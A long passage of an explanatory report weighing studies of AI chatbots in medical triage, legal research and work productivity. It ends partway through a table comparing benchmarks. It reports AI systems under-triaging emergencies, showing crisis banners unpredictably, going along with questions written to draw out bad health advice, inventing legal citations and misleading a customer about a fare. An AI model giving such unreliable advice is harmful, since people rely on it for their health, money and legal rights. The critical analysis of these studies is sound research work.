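Only four of the 60 vignettes had D as their single correct answer. They came from two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, each written with and without measurements. Each vignette had 16 variants, and ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 33 of the 64 responses.

| Emergency vignette | Under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Asthma, with measurements | 13 of 16 |
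| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 5 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| All four | 33 of 64 |

Asthma therefore accounts for 28 of the 33 failures. The 64 responses are also much weaker evidence than responses to 64 different emergencies would be, because the variants describe the same illness. A referee raised both points in the published peer review of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, and added that the model had not really been tested 960 times if the variations barely affected its output.

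During the review, the team added four textbook emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health told the patient to go to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Adding these responses to the original 64 would reduce the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure estimates how many real emergencies the product would miss, because the researchers chose the illnesses and did not weight them by how often they occur.

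Mount Sinai's announcement of the study, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), mentions the good results on textbook emergencies. But it says the product under-triaged "more than half" of the cases that required emergency care, without explaining that there were only four vignettes.

OpenAI objected to how the team asked the questions. A company spokesperson, Brianna Bower, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?* reports that the company also said the product is meant for continuing conversations in which users can add details and ask follow-up questions.

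Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that their format excludes the hedged advice an open conversation might produce, but they argue that a product that fails on clear clinical descriptions is unlikely to do better on the incomplete ones patients write. The Oxford trial supports the premise that people leave out important facts. It doesn't settle the argument, because a chatbot that asks good questions can recover some of those facts, and the ChatGPT Health test didn't allow it to ask any.

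### How the answer format changes the score

The prompts in the ChatGPT Health test resembled an exam. The product had to use only the information in the message, choose one letter from A to D, state its confidence, and choose even if it would normally ask questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies of how much these rules affected the result. The team tested other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through developer interfaces because ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, where most of the team works.

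For the first study, the researchers wrote 17 scenarios and gave them to five models. Average accuracy was 63.6% with the exam rules and 70.1% with ordinary patient messages and free-text replies. The effect was far larger in a follow-up on one asthma case, where they kept the medical content the same and changed only the answer format. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in 0 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. GPT-5.2 went from 4 to 25 and Gemini 3 Flash from 6 to 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

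In an early version of the paper, the team presented only this study and argued that natural interaction "rescues" the models' judgement. The second study led them to withdraw that general claim. In it, they tested six models in four formats, using one variant of each of the 60 original vignettes. They also asked a language model to rewrite the vignettes as a patient might put them, without adding or removing facts. A doctor checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or the apparent urgency.

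| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triaged, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the exam rules | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's words | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Letting the models answer in free text did not help overall, and it produced the worst score on the emergency vignettes. Their under-triage rate rose to almost exactly the 52% that Ramaswamy and colleagues had reported for ChatGPT Health under the exam rules.

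The likely reason is the way the team scored free text. Two AI judges converted each reply's main recommendation into a letter. For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis and no measurements, the typical reply was to check glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or there was no way to check. The scale has no letter for same-day care, which falls between C ("within 24 to 48 hours") and D ("now"). The judges often marked this reply as C, and every free-text reply they placed below D received a C.

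When cases were described in patients' words, about 60% of all the free-text replies gave advice that depended on something the model had not been told, and 37% asked the patient at least one question. In real use, the patient would answer and the advice could change, which neither a forced choice of letter nor a single free-text reply can show. Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider a test with scripted patient answers the most important experiment still missing.

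Their study also has weaknesses. The models wrote a new reply for each format, so the differences between formats combine changes in the advice with changes in the scoring. The two judges disagreed on 11.5% of the free-text replies to the rewritten cases. Only one doctor reviewed a sample of the replies, rating 20 of 23 as safe, and the sample did not represent all replies.

### What survives of the original claim

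The evidence does not support the claim that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies. That figure depended on two illnesses, and other models' rates on the same vignettes range from 17% to 50% depending on the format. These results don't show that ChatGPT Health performs well, however, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues never tested it. On the single variant of each vignette that they used, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergencies, according to Ramaswamy's published data.

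The asthma result is harder to dismiss. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the version with measurements, ChatGPT Health identified the slightly raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of inadequate breathing, but usually recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The six other models also mostly rated the symptoms-only version below D, whatever the format. Ramaswamy's three doctors considered the case an emergency under the guidelines. The doctor in the Australian audit did not, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Either way, ChatGPT Health's answer is a problem, because letting someone with worsening asthma wait two days is less cautious than telling them to be seen today.

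ChatGPT Health also under-triaged ketoacidosis in 5 of 16 responses when it had the laboratory results, and in none when it had only the symptoms. It treated some of the results as reassuring. The six models in the replication recommended the emergency department for this patient in every run and every format. According to the study's log, ChatGPT Health ran on a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, which may explain some of the difference.

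The banner that links users with suicidal thoughts to a crisis line appeared inconsistently, a finding that does not depend on how the letters were scored. In one case, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only the patient's account and in none when it also included normal blood test results. Ten of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts never triggered it.

Mount Sinai's announcement goes further, describing the alerts as "inverted" relative to risk, with alerts appearing more reliably in lower-risk cases. The counts in Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplement only weakly support this. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) about patients who had identified a method and in 25 of 128 (20%) about patients who had not. The counts better support the conclusion that the banner appeared unpredictably, which is itself a serious problem in a safeguard.

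In the test, comments from friends or relatives could also change the advice. When two levels of urgency were acceptable, recommendations shifted in 13.3% of responses with such a comment and 3.3% without one. Nearly all of these shifts stayed within the acceptable range. The team found no significant effect of race or sex, but the numbers were too small to rule out a meaningful one.

### Questions designed to mislead

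A study in *BMJ Open* produced another widely reported figure, that half of chatbots' answers to medical questions are problematic. In February 2025, its researchers asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. According to BMJ Group's announcement, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026), the researchers chose subjects already prone to misinformation and wrote the questions to "strain" the models towards bad advice.

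Two experts in each subject rated the answers. They counted an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment, or to harm if followed without professional guidance. *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, from CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that 49.6% of the 250 answers were problematic, including 19.6% (49 answers) that were highly problematic. Open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of those 49. Closed questions, which often had a single correct answer, produced far fewer.

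The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. No chatbot gave a fully accurate list of references. The chatbots refused only two questions and rarely added caveats, so a reader would have had few signs of which answers to doubt.

The researchers accept that their approach may have overstated how common problematic answers are, because most people don't ask questions designed to produce bad advice. The headline doesn't mention this and describes the questions only as "evidence based". The models were 14 months old when the journal published the results in April 2026. The study is good evidence that these chatbots could go along with dubious health claims in early 2025.

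### Studies with patients and app users

Three studies published in 2026 involved people with real health concerns. Google staff led or co-led all three, using Google's own models. None had a group that went without a chatbot, so unlike the Oxford trial, they cannot show whether people would have been better off with a search engine. They do test having the chatbot interview the patient, which is one of the remedies the Oxford results suggest.

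Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to one of five chatbots built on Gemini. One answered health questions and let the user lead. The other four asked follow-up questions, either from a standard medical interview or chosen by the model, before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. The team checked the lists against diagnoses that 1,228 participants later reported receiving from a health professional. The four interviewing chatbots were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let users lead. The standard questions and the model's own questions worked about equally well.

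About 78% of lists included the reported diagnosis among their first five entries, which was the standard for accuracy. In a group of 1,509 people recruited outside the app, the figure was 73%. Doctors who read the same conversations in 517 cases did worse than the AI, but they could not examine the patient or ask their own questions, so the result does not mean that the AI would outperform a doctor in a consultation. Breda and colleagues also relied on patients to report their diagnoses correctly.

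A chatbot that begins by asking questions addresses the problem of incomplete messages seen in the Oxford trial. But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, not what the user concluded from it, and the larger loss in the Oxford trial came at that later stage. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), an earlier Google study of 130 people, participants preferred a chatbot that asked for context to one that did not.

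*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined what users got out of the conversation, but only through their own reports. In the Google Health app, 802 American adults preparing for a doctor's appointment used either a chatbot that led them through the preparation step by step or one with minimal instructions, both running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Afterwards, 73.8% of those who used the structured version felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of the others. Doctors who did not know which version they were reading also rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive and both versions as similarly safe.

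Users' and doctors' ratings of the same conversations were not significantly correlated, so how well prepared a patient feels is a poor guide to the medical quality of the preparation. The survey also covered only 460 of the 866 conversations, and people who found the chatbot useless may have been less likely to answer.

The third study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), tested AMIE, a Google system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a working clinic. One hundred patients in Boston talked to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A doctor watched every conversation live and could stop it, but never had to. Eight weeks later, the team compared AMIE's list of possible diagnoses with the final diagnosis in each patient's records. The final diagnosis was on the list in 90% of cases and among the first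 three entries in 75%.

Blinded evaluators judged AMIE's diagnoses to be about as good as those of the clinicians who saw the patients, but found the clinicians' treatment plans more practical and more cost-effective. The comparison was not fully independent, because the clinicians had received AMIE's transcript and list of diagnoses before the appointment. The clinic had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded mental health complaints and pregnant patients, so it provides no evidence on the kinds of cases that caused the most concern in the ChatGPT Health test. Even for the patients included, 100 conversations without an intervention are compatible with a true intervention rate of up to about 3%.

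## Legal research: what was advertised and what courts and tests found

Companies have advertised legal AI both as a substitute for a lawyer and as a research tool that does not invent court cases. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, took action against the seller of a "robot lawyer". Stanford University researchers tested research tools that legal publishers had promoted as free of hallucinations. Judges have written more than 2,000 decisions about filings that appear to contain AI hallucinations, though that count does not measure how often the problem occurs.

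### The "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to an online service it called "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC's *DoNotPay, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), the company said the service could write "ironclad" demand letters, draft contracts and small claims court complaints, challenge speeding tickets, and appeal parking tickets.

The FTC charged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its "AI lawyer" performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to check the quality and accuracy of its legal features. Under US advertising law, a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so the lack of testing was a problem regardless of how often the service made mistakes.

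The FTC approved the final order by five votes to none in January 2025. The order required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify everyone who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also forbids the company to claim that the service works as well as a human lawyer without adequate evidence, and the FTC says the ban extends to claims about replacing any other professional service. In letters to people who commented on the draft, the FTC described the required standard as "competent and reliable evidence".

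ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reports that DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court ruled on how good the service was. Part of the subscription period came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The case therefore provides little evidence about what current chatbots can do in law, but it shows that a regulator can act on an unsupported claim without first measuring the product's error rate.

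### Testing "hallucination-free" research tools

Legal publishers made narrower claims, aimed at lawyers. Casetext said retrieval was "eliminating" hallucinations, Thomson Reuters said it avoided them, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. Their tools retrieve text from a database of real cases and statutes, which should make invented cases much rarer.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) reports the first preregistered test of AI legal research tools, for which the team published its plan before collecting results. The team asked the tools just over 200 questions. Some were ordinary research questions, and others concerned a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law, asked for simple facts about a case, or contained a false premise.

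An answer counted as a hallucination if it was incorrect or if it cited a source that did not support it. Refusals and answers without supporting citations counted as incomplete. This definition of hallucination covers much more than invented cases. When asked about the legal standard for abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a real case that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The answer was outdated, like the tax rates that Which? found, and a lawyer who checked only whether the case existed would have missed the error. Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI accepted a false premise that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented from the ruling that legalized same-sex marriage, when she had joined the majority.

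Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions, Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research on 33%, and GPT-4, working without a legal database, on 43%. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, hallucinated on 17% too, but it gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. Hallucinations therefore made up more than two-fifths of its complete answers.

The vendors objected to the study. Its first version covered Ask Practical Law AI but not the Westlaw tool, because Thomson Reuters had not given the researchers access to it. The company replied that Practical Law relies on guides written by its editors and was the wrong product for general questions about case law. It then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, which had the highest hallucination rate of the three tools in the revised version. Thomson Reuters said its own tests had found about 90% accuracy.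 LexisNexis argued that it had promised only that each linked citation leads to a real document, not that every statement in an answer is free of hallucinations. That is a fair reading of "hallucination-free legal citations", but a link to a real document is of limited use if the document doesn't support the sentence that cites it.

The rates also depend on the questions, many of which the team designed to be difficult. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites another 2024 study in which GPT-4 hallucinated on 58% of questions about federal court cases and Meta's Llama 2 on 88%. Neither study estimates how often a lawyer's ordinary query gets a wrong answer, and companies have since replaced the models in both.

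The old figures are still cited. In June 2026, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* stated in the present tense that legal research systems with retrieval hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%, citing "a 2025 article". That article is the Stanford study, which a journal published a year after the tests, so the publication date makes the figures seem newer than they are.

More recent evidence on these products comes mainly from courts. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product, and the appeals court warned that the risk of errors remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". Entries from late April 2026 in the researcher Damien Charlotin's database also name CoCounsel and LexisNexis products. These cases show that filings prepared with legal tools still contained invented material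 in 2026, but they don't establish whether the rate is closer to 17% or to 1%.

### How an invented citation arises

A citation to an American case follows a strict pattern. In *Obergefell v. Hodges*, 576 U.S. 644 (2015), Obergefell and Hodges are the parties, 576 is the volume, "U.S." is the series that publishes Supreme Court decisions, and 644 is the first page. A language model has learned this pattern from many examples, so it can fill in each part with something plausible even if it has no suitable case to draw on.

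The user's request often makes this worse. Lawyers typically ask for a case that supports a particular argument, but there may not be one. People without legal training may also start from a popular misconception about the law. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, the most worrying outcome is a model that bases its answer on that misconception.

An invented citation can easily pass a quick reading because its format is correct, the parties have ordinary names, and the court exists. The summary also fits the argument closely because the model was asked to support that argument. A reader can tell that the case is invented only by looking it up, and a brief may cite dozens of cases.

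*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), which tests software for finding false citations, distinguishes citations to cases that do not exist, citations with the wrong case name, and accurate citations to cases whose content the filing misrepresents. A database search exposes the first two in seconds, but someone has to read the judgment to find the third.

The paper's test set contains 4,499 citations, 1,107 of them false. The researchers started with appeals court briefs filed before 2022, which were unlikely to contain AI-written text. They replaced a case name or citation with the same false version everywhere it appeared in a brief, so that software could not find the error by comparing one mention with another. They made about a quarter of the citations false to create a useful test, so that share is not an estimate of how common false citations are in real filings. *Can AI reduce burdens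 on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson at Princeton, examines whether similar software could help courts check the filings they receive.

### From *Mata v. Avianca* to 2,184 cases

The first widely known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline in New York. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists ten cases in it that ChatGPT fabricated. On 22 June 2023 the judge found that two lawyers had acted in bad faith through "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court" and imposed a $5,000 penalty. Much of the problem was how the lawyers acted after others questioned the cases.

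Charlotin's database tracks decisions worldwide in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported about 712 entries in late December 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reported more than 1,200 by early April 2026, and the database had 2,184 on 10 October. The United Kingdom's share is much smaller. A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in late October, according to Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

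Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries in the October version. People representing themselves account for 885 of them (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). The rest involve expert witnesses, prosecutors, judges and others. The number of entries involving American lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

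AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported that people caught filing such briefs had most often used chatbots. The database only weakly supports this, because 466 of the 587 lawyer entries do not identify the tool. Of the 117 that do, about 57 name ChatGPT or a GPT model, 14 name Claude, and 30 to 40 name a product made for lawyers. ChatGPT has far more users than its rivals, so its higher count doesn't show that it is more likely to invent cases.

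Penalties for lawyers vary widely. Vaquill found a dollar amount in 158 of the 587 entries, with a median of $3,000. These amounts include the other side's legal fees as well as fines. The largest was about $110,000, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, where the court held that deleting the fake cases did not correct a filing that kept the statements of law they had supported. A Los Angeles judge ordered an attorney for the insurer State Farm to pay $999.99, one cent less than the amount that requires a report to the state bar, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*.

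Candour can reduce the penalty. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, another appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them from practising before it for six months, and said that early disclosure might have led to a lighter penalty.

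Judges usually treat people without lawyers more gently. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that New York's state courts were not imposing big fines on them. Charlotin's database shows the same pattern in late April 2026. Of 28 entries about self-represented people dated 22 to 30 April, 16 record a warning and none records a fine. But courts struck out or ignored some of their arguments, which could be a more serious loss than a fine. In one Iowa appeal, the judges treated issues as abandoned because the litigant had offered no valid authority for them.

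Invented cases have also appeared in legal decisions. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a trial court's order, and the database attributes the fabricated citations in that case to a prosecutor and a judge. Two weeks earlier, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that did not exist.

### Why the count is not an error rate

Charlotin's total of 2,184 is not a count of lawyers sanctioned for AI errors. Most of the American entries do not involve lawyers, many record only a warning, and some are cases in which the court did not confirm that anyone had used AI. The total also rises when he finds older decisions.

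The database also undercounts invented citations, because it misses those that nobody noticed and those that a judge dealt with in passing or without a written decision. Like other incident records, it can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI.

The number of filings caught with invented citations can rise while the rate falls. Suppose judges catch invented citations in 100 of the 100,000 AI-assisted documents filed one year, and in 300 of the million filed the next. The count has tripled, but the rate has fallen from 0.1% to 0.03%. The count would also rise if judges checked more carefully, even if the tools stayed the same. The growth since 2023 is good evidence that courts have a growing problem, but it doesn't show that chatbots have become worse at legal citations.

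### AI-written complaints in state courts

Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, published in November 2026, describes a Stanford study that looked for signs of AI writing in complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, from courts in four US states. In Santa Clara County, California, almost no complaints filed in 2022 showed such signs, but more than a third of those filed in 2026 did. The share in San Francisco was also more than a third. Both figures exclude debt collection cases, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026).

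Signs of AI use rose most steeply in complaints filed by people without lawyers. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reports that in Santa Clara, the share of these complaints with such signs rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026. About a third of complaints filed by attorneys there also showed signs of AI use.

These numbers need care because, in the team's own results, one detector classed as few as 10% or as many as 98% of the county's 2026 complaints as AI-written, depending only on its settings. Detectors rely on habits of wording common in AI text, but legal writing has a narrow vocabulary and many standard phrases, which leave less to detect. Commercial detectors may also have been trained on little legal text.

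To choose settings, the researchers needed documents they knew were AI-written. They used nearly 1,000 filings, drawn from Charlotin's database, in which judges had flagged fake citations, along with comparison documents. They then estimated how many new complaints were closer to the flagged filings than to filings from before ChatGPT.

This method probably misses careful users, because a chatbot's draft that a lawyer has edited and checked for citation errors is quite unlike the filings that got people into trouble. The team describes its estimates as conservative. The method could also flag text that people wrote themselves. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, a critique of an earlier study of federal courts, cites research in which detectors disproportionately flagged text by non-native English speakers. It also cites a test in which paraphrasing AI text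 cut one detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%. Comparison with older filings should remove some of the bias, since non-native speakers also filed complaints before ChatGPT, but it can't correct for other changes in how people write.

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026), the study that Georgetown criticized, also has evidence that does not depend on a detector. It uses records of more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share of cases with a self-represented party rose from a long-run average of about 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 financial year. The rise was concentrated in types of case that rely on formulaic documents, where a chatbot would help most. The timing and pattern are consistent with an effect of AI, but court records alone cannot rule out other causes.

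A count of AI-assisted complaints doesn't show whether the people who filed them did any better in court. *The New Pro Se* (2026), another study of federal lawsuits, argues that generative AI may also change whether a person without a lawyer sues over a grievance at all. Any additional plaintiffs could include people with good claims they could not have drafted alone and people with weak claims they would otherwise have dropped. A fair test of the effect on outcomes would randomly assign litigants to work with or without a chatbot, as the Oxford researchers did with their participants. Daniel Ho, a co-author of the state-court study, told reporters that AI could improve complaints from people who otherwise have little access to legal knowledge, but he also worried about arguments that cite real cases and still should not be relied on.

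### Who answers for a chatbot's statements

Courts hold the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for its citations, whatever tool produced them. The best-known ruling on customers who rely on a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Bengio and colleagues list the bereavement discount from that case among their examples of hallucination.

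On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that customers could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of their ticket being issued, even if they had already travelled. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 in total and applied for the discount within a week. Air Canada refused, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

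The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it had carelessly given inaccurate information, and that relying on it was reasonable and had caused a loss. Air Canada argued it was not liable for information from its chatbot, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

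The decision is narrower than many retellings suggest. A small claims tribunal does not set binding precedent, and Air Canada may have weakened its defence by failing to produce the contract terms it relied on. The airline also gave no information about how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may not have used a large language model, which makes the case a poor example of hallucination. But the tribunal's reasoning did not depend on the technology and would apply equally to a modern chatbot.

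In May 2025, a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim against OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings about errors and to the fact that the journalist had not believed the statement. Moffatt, by contrast, had believed the airline's chatbot and lost money. The chatbot's statement was also about the airline's own prices, which the airline was in the best position to get right.

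## Work: trials of whether chatbots make people more productive

A chatbot that makes mistakes can still make its user more productive if it saves more time than the user spends finding and fixing them. People are poor judges of whether a chatbot is saving them time. In a 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, yet believed that it had made them 20% faster. A later trial suggests a real speed-up, but so many programmers refused to work without AI that the organisers do not trust their estimate.

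In other tests, AI agents do whole pieces of paid work alone. Their success rates range from 15.8% on freelance projects to 74% on office tasks, mostly because the work in the two tests is very different.

### The 2025 trial of experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. The 16 participants were open-source developers working on mature projects they had known for an average of five years.

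The developers chose their own tasks and described each one before METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. They recorded how long each of the 246 tasks took. Because every developer worked under both conditions, differences in skill between people could not explain the result. Describing the tasks first also prevented developers from saving the easy ones for one condition. When AI was available, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

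Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, though the margin of error is wide, from 2% to 39%.

The developers did not have to use AI on the tasks where METR allowed it. If they had known when it would help, they could have ignored it the rest of the time and been no slower than usual. The slowdown therefore means they often used it when it made them slower, and their estimates afterwards suggest they did not notice.

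Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible contributors to the slowdown, including the projects' size and quality standards and the developers' experience with AI tools. People who have known a codebase for years may also gain less from a model that had no previous exposure to it.

A trial at Google had found the opposite a year earlier. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 of the company's engineers the same complex programming task, with or without three AI features. Those with AI were about 21% faster, again with a wide margin of error. Google's engineers used the company's own tools on an assigned task, while METR's worked on their own projects. Paradis and colleagues warn that their figure may not apply to other tools or later dates, and METR's may not either.

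### The follow-up and the people who would not take part

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were becoming common among open-source developers. It covered 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In results published in February, METR (2026) found that the ten returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. The margins of error run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so AI could have slightly slowed either group.

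METR's larger concern was the people and tasks missing from the data. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

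A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers withhold a few of the tasks that AI speeds up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI saves 25% of the time over all ten. If the developer keeps four of the five faster tasks out of the trial, the remaining six take 5.5 hours with AI instead of six, and the measured saving is about 8%.

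METR's pay cut, from $150 an hour in the first trial to $50 in the second, probably added to the problem. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others could not say how long a task had taken, because they had worked on something else while an agent ran. The finished code also differed in quality, for instance in how much testing and documentation came with it.

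METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound and believes that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it says the data are only very weak evidence of how much more. The 19% slowdown is a sound result about one group using early 2025 tools, but it doesn't show the effect of current ones. No figure of similar quality has replaced it. METR's later pilot, which compared Claude Fable 5 with an older Claude model, suggests that newer tools have added to the gain, but everyone in it had AI, so it didn't measure the gain over working without AI.

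That pilot gave everyone the same fixed task, which was one of several remedies METR had proposed in February. Another is to assign each person to work entirely with or entirely without AI. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but it would make refusals more likely and require more participants for an equally precise result.

Surveys avoid the problem because nobody has to give anything up. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how much faster AI had made them around March 2026 and, separately, how much more value they produced. The two can differ, since a person may use AI to do more work of little importance. METR warns that people answer such questions inaccurately. In its first trial, the developers' estimates were off by 39 percentage points.

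### Whole jobs without a person

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests whether an AI agent can complete a freelance project on its own. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it from commissions that freelancers had completed on the platform Upwork. According to Epoch AI's description, *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark has 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The original work took more than 6,000 hours and was worth over $140,000.

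An agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare the result with what the paid freelancer delivered. The agent succeeds if its work is at least as good, and gets no credit for a nearly finished job. Scale Labs, the Scale AI unit that runs the evaluations, uses a majority vote of three evaluators and reports 94.4% agreement.

The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out. Less than a year later, in July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported success rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The last figure is 38 of the 240 projects. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported 16.1%, a difference of less than one project.

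Better models explain only part of this rise, because the testers also improved the conditions. Early agents had an hour per project and little of the right software. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the first one's drafts until they improved. These changes make the newer scores a better measure of what the models can do, but make it harder to tell how much the models improved.

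Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. If every attempt had used the full budget, each success would have cost about $950, compared with the average of $600 that clients had paid the freelancers. The actual cost per success was lower because most attempts did not reach the limit, but a client would also have to pay someone to find the good results.

Bad results can look good at first glance. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but the picture came from an image generator and the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. Fable 5's engagement ring was much better than earlier attempts but had crudely rounded prongs. The Center for AI Safety published three examples of Fable 5's output and considers none of them acceptable as finished work.

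AI judges missed many such faults. The centre built an agent to grade the projects and adjusted it until its average matched the human verdicts on four earlier models. On newer models, it passed far more projects than people did: 17.9% against 6.3% for GPT-5.5, and 18.8% against 8.3% for Opus 4.8. It still ranked the models almost correctly. An AI judge may therefore be adequate for comparing two models but misleading about whether either is good enough to use.

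### Why GDPval scores are so much higher

GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, such as preparing a quote for a medical equipment customer or answering a question about a government savings plan. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the better one or declare a tie. Brand and Burnham compared GDPval with another benchmark in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, written for Epoch AI in February 2026.

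| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
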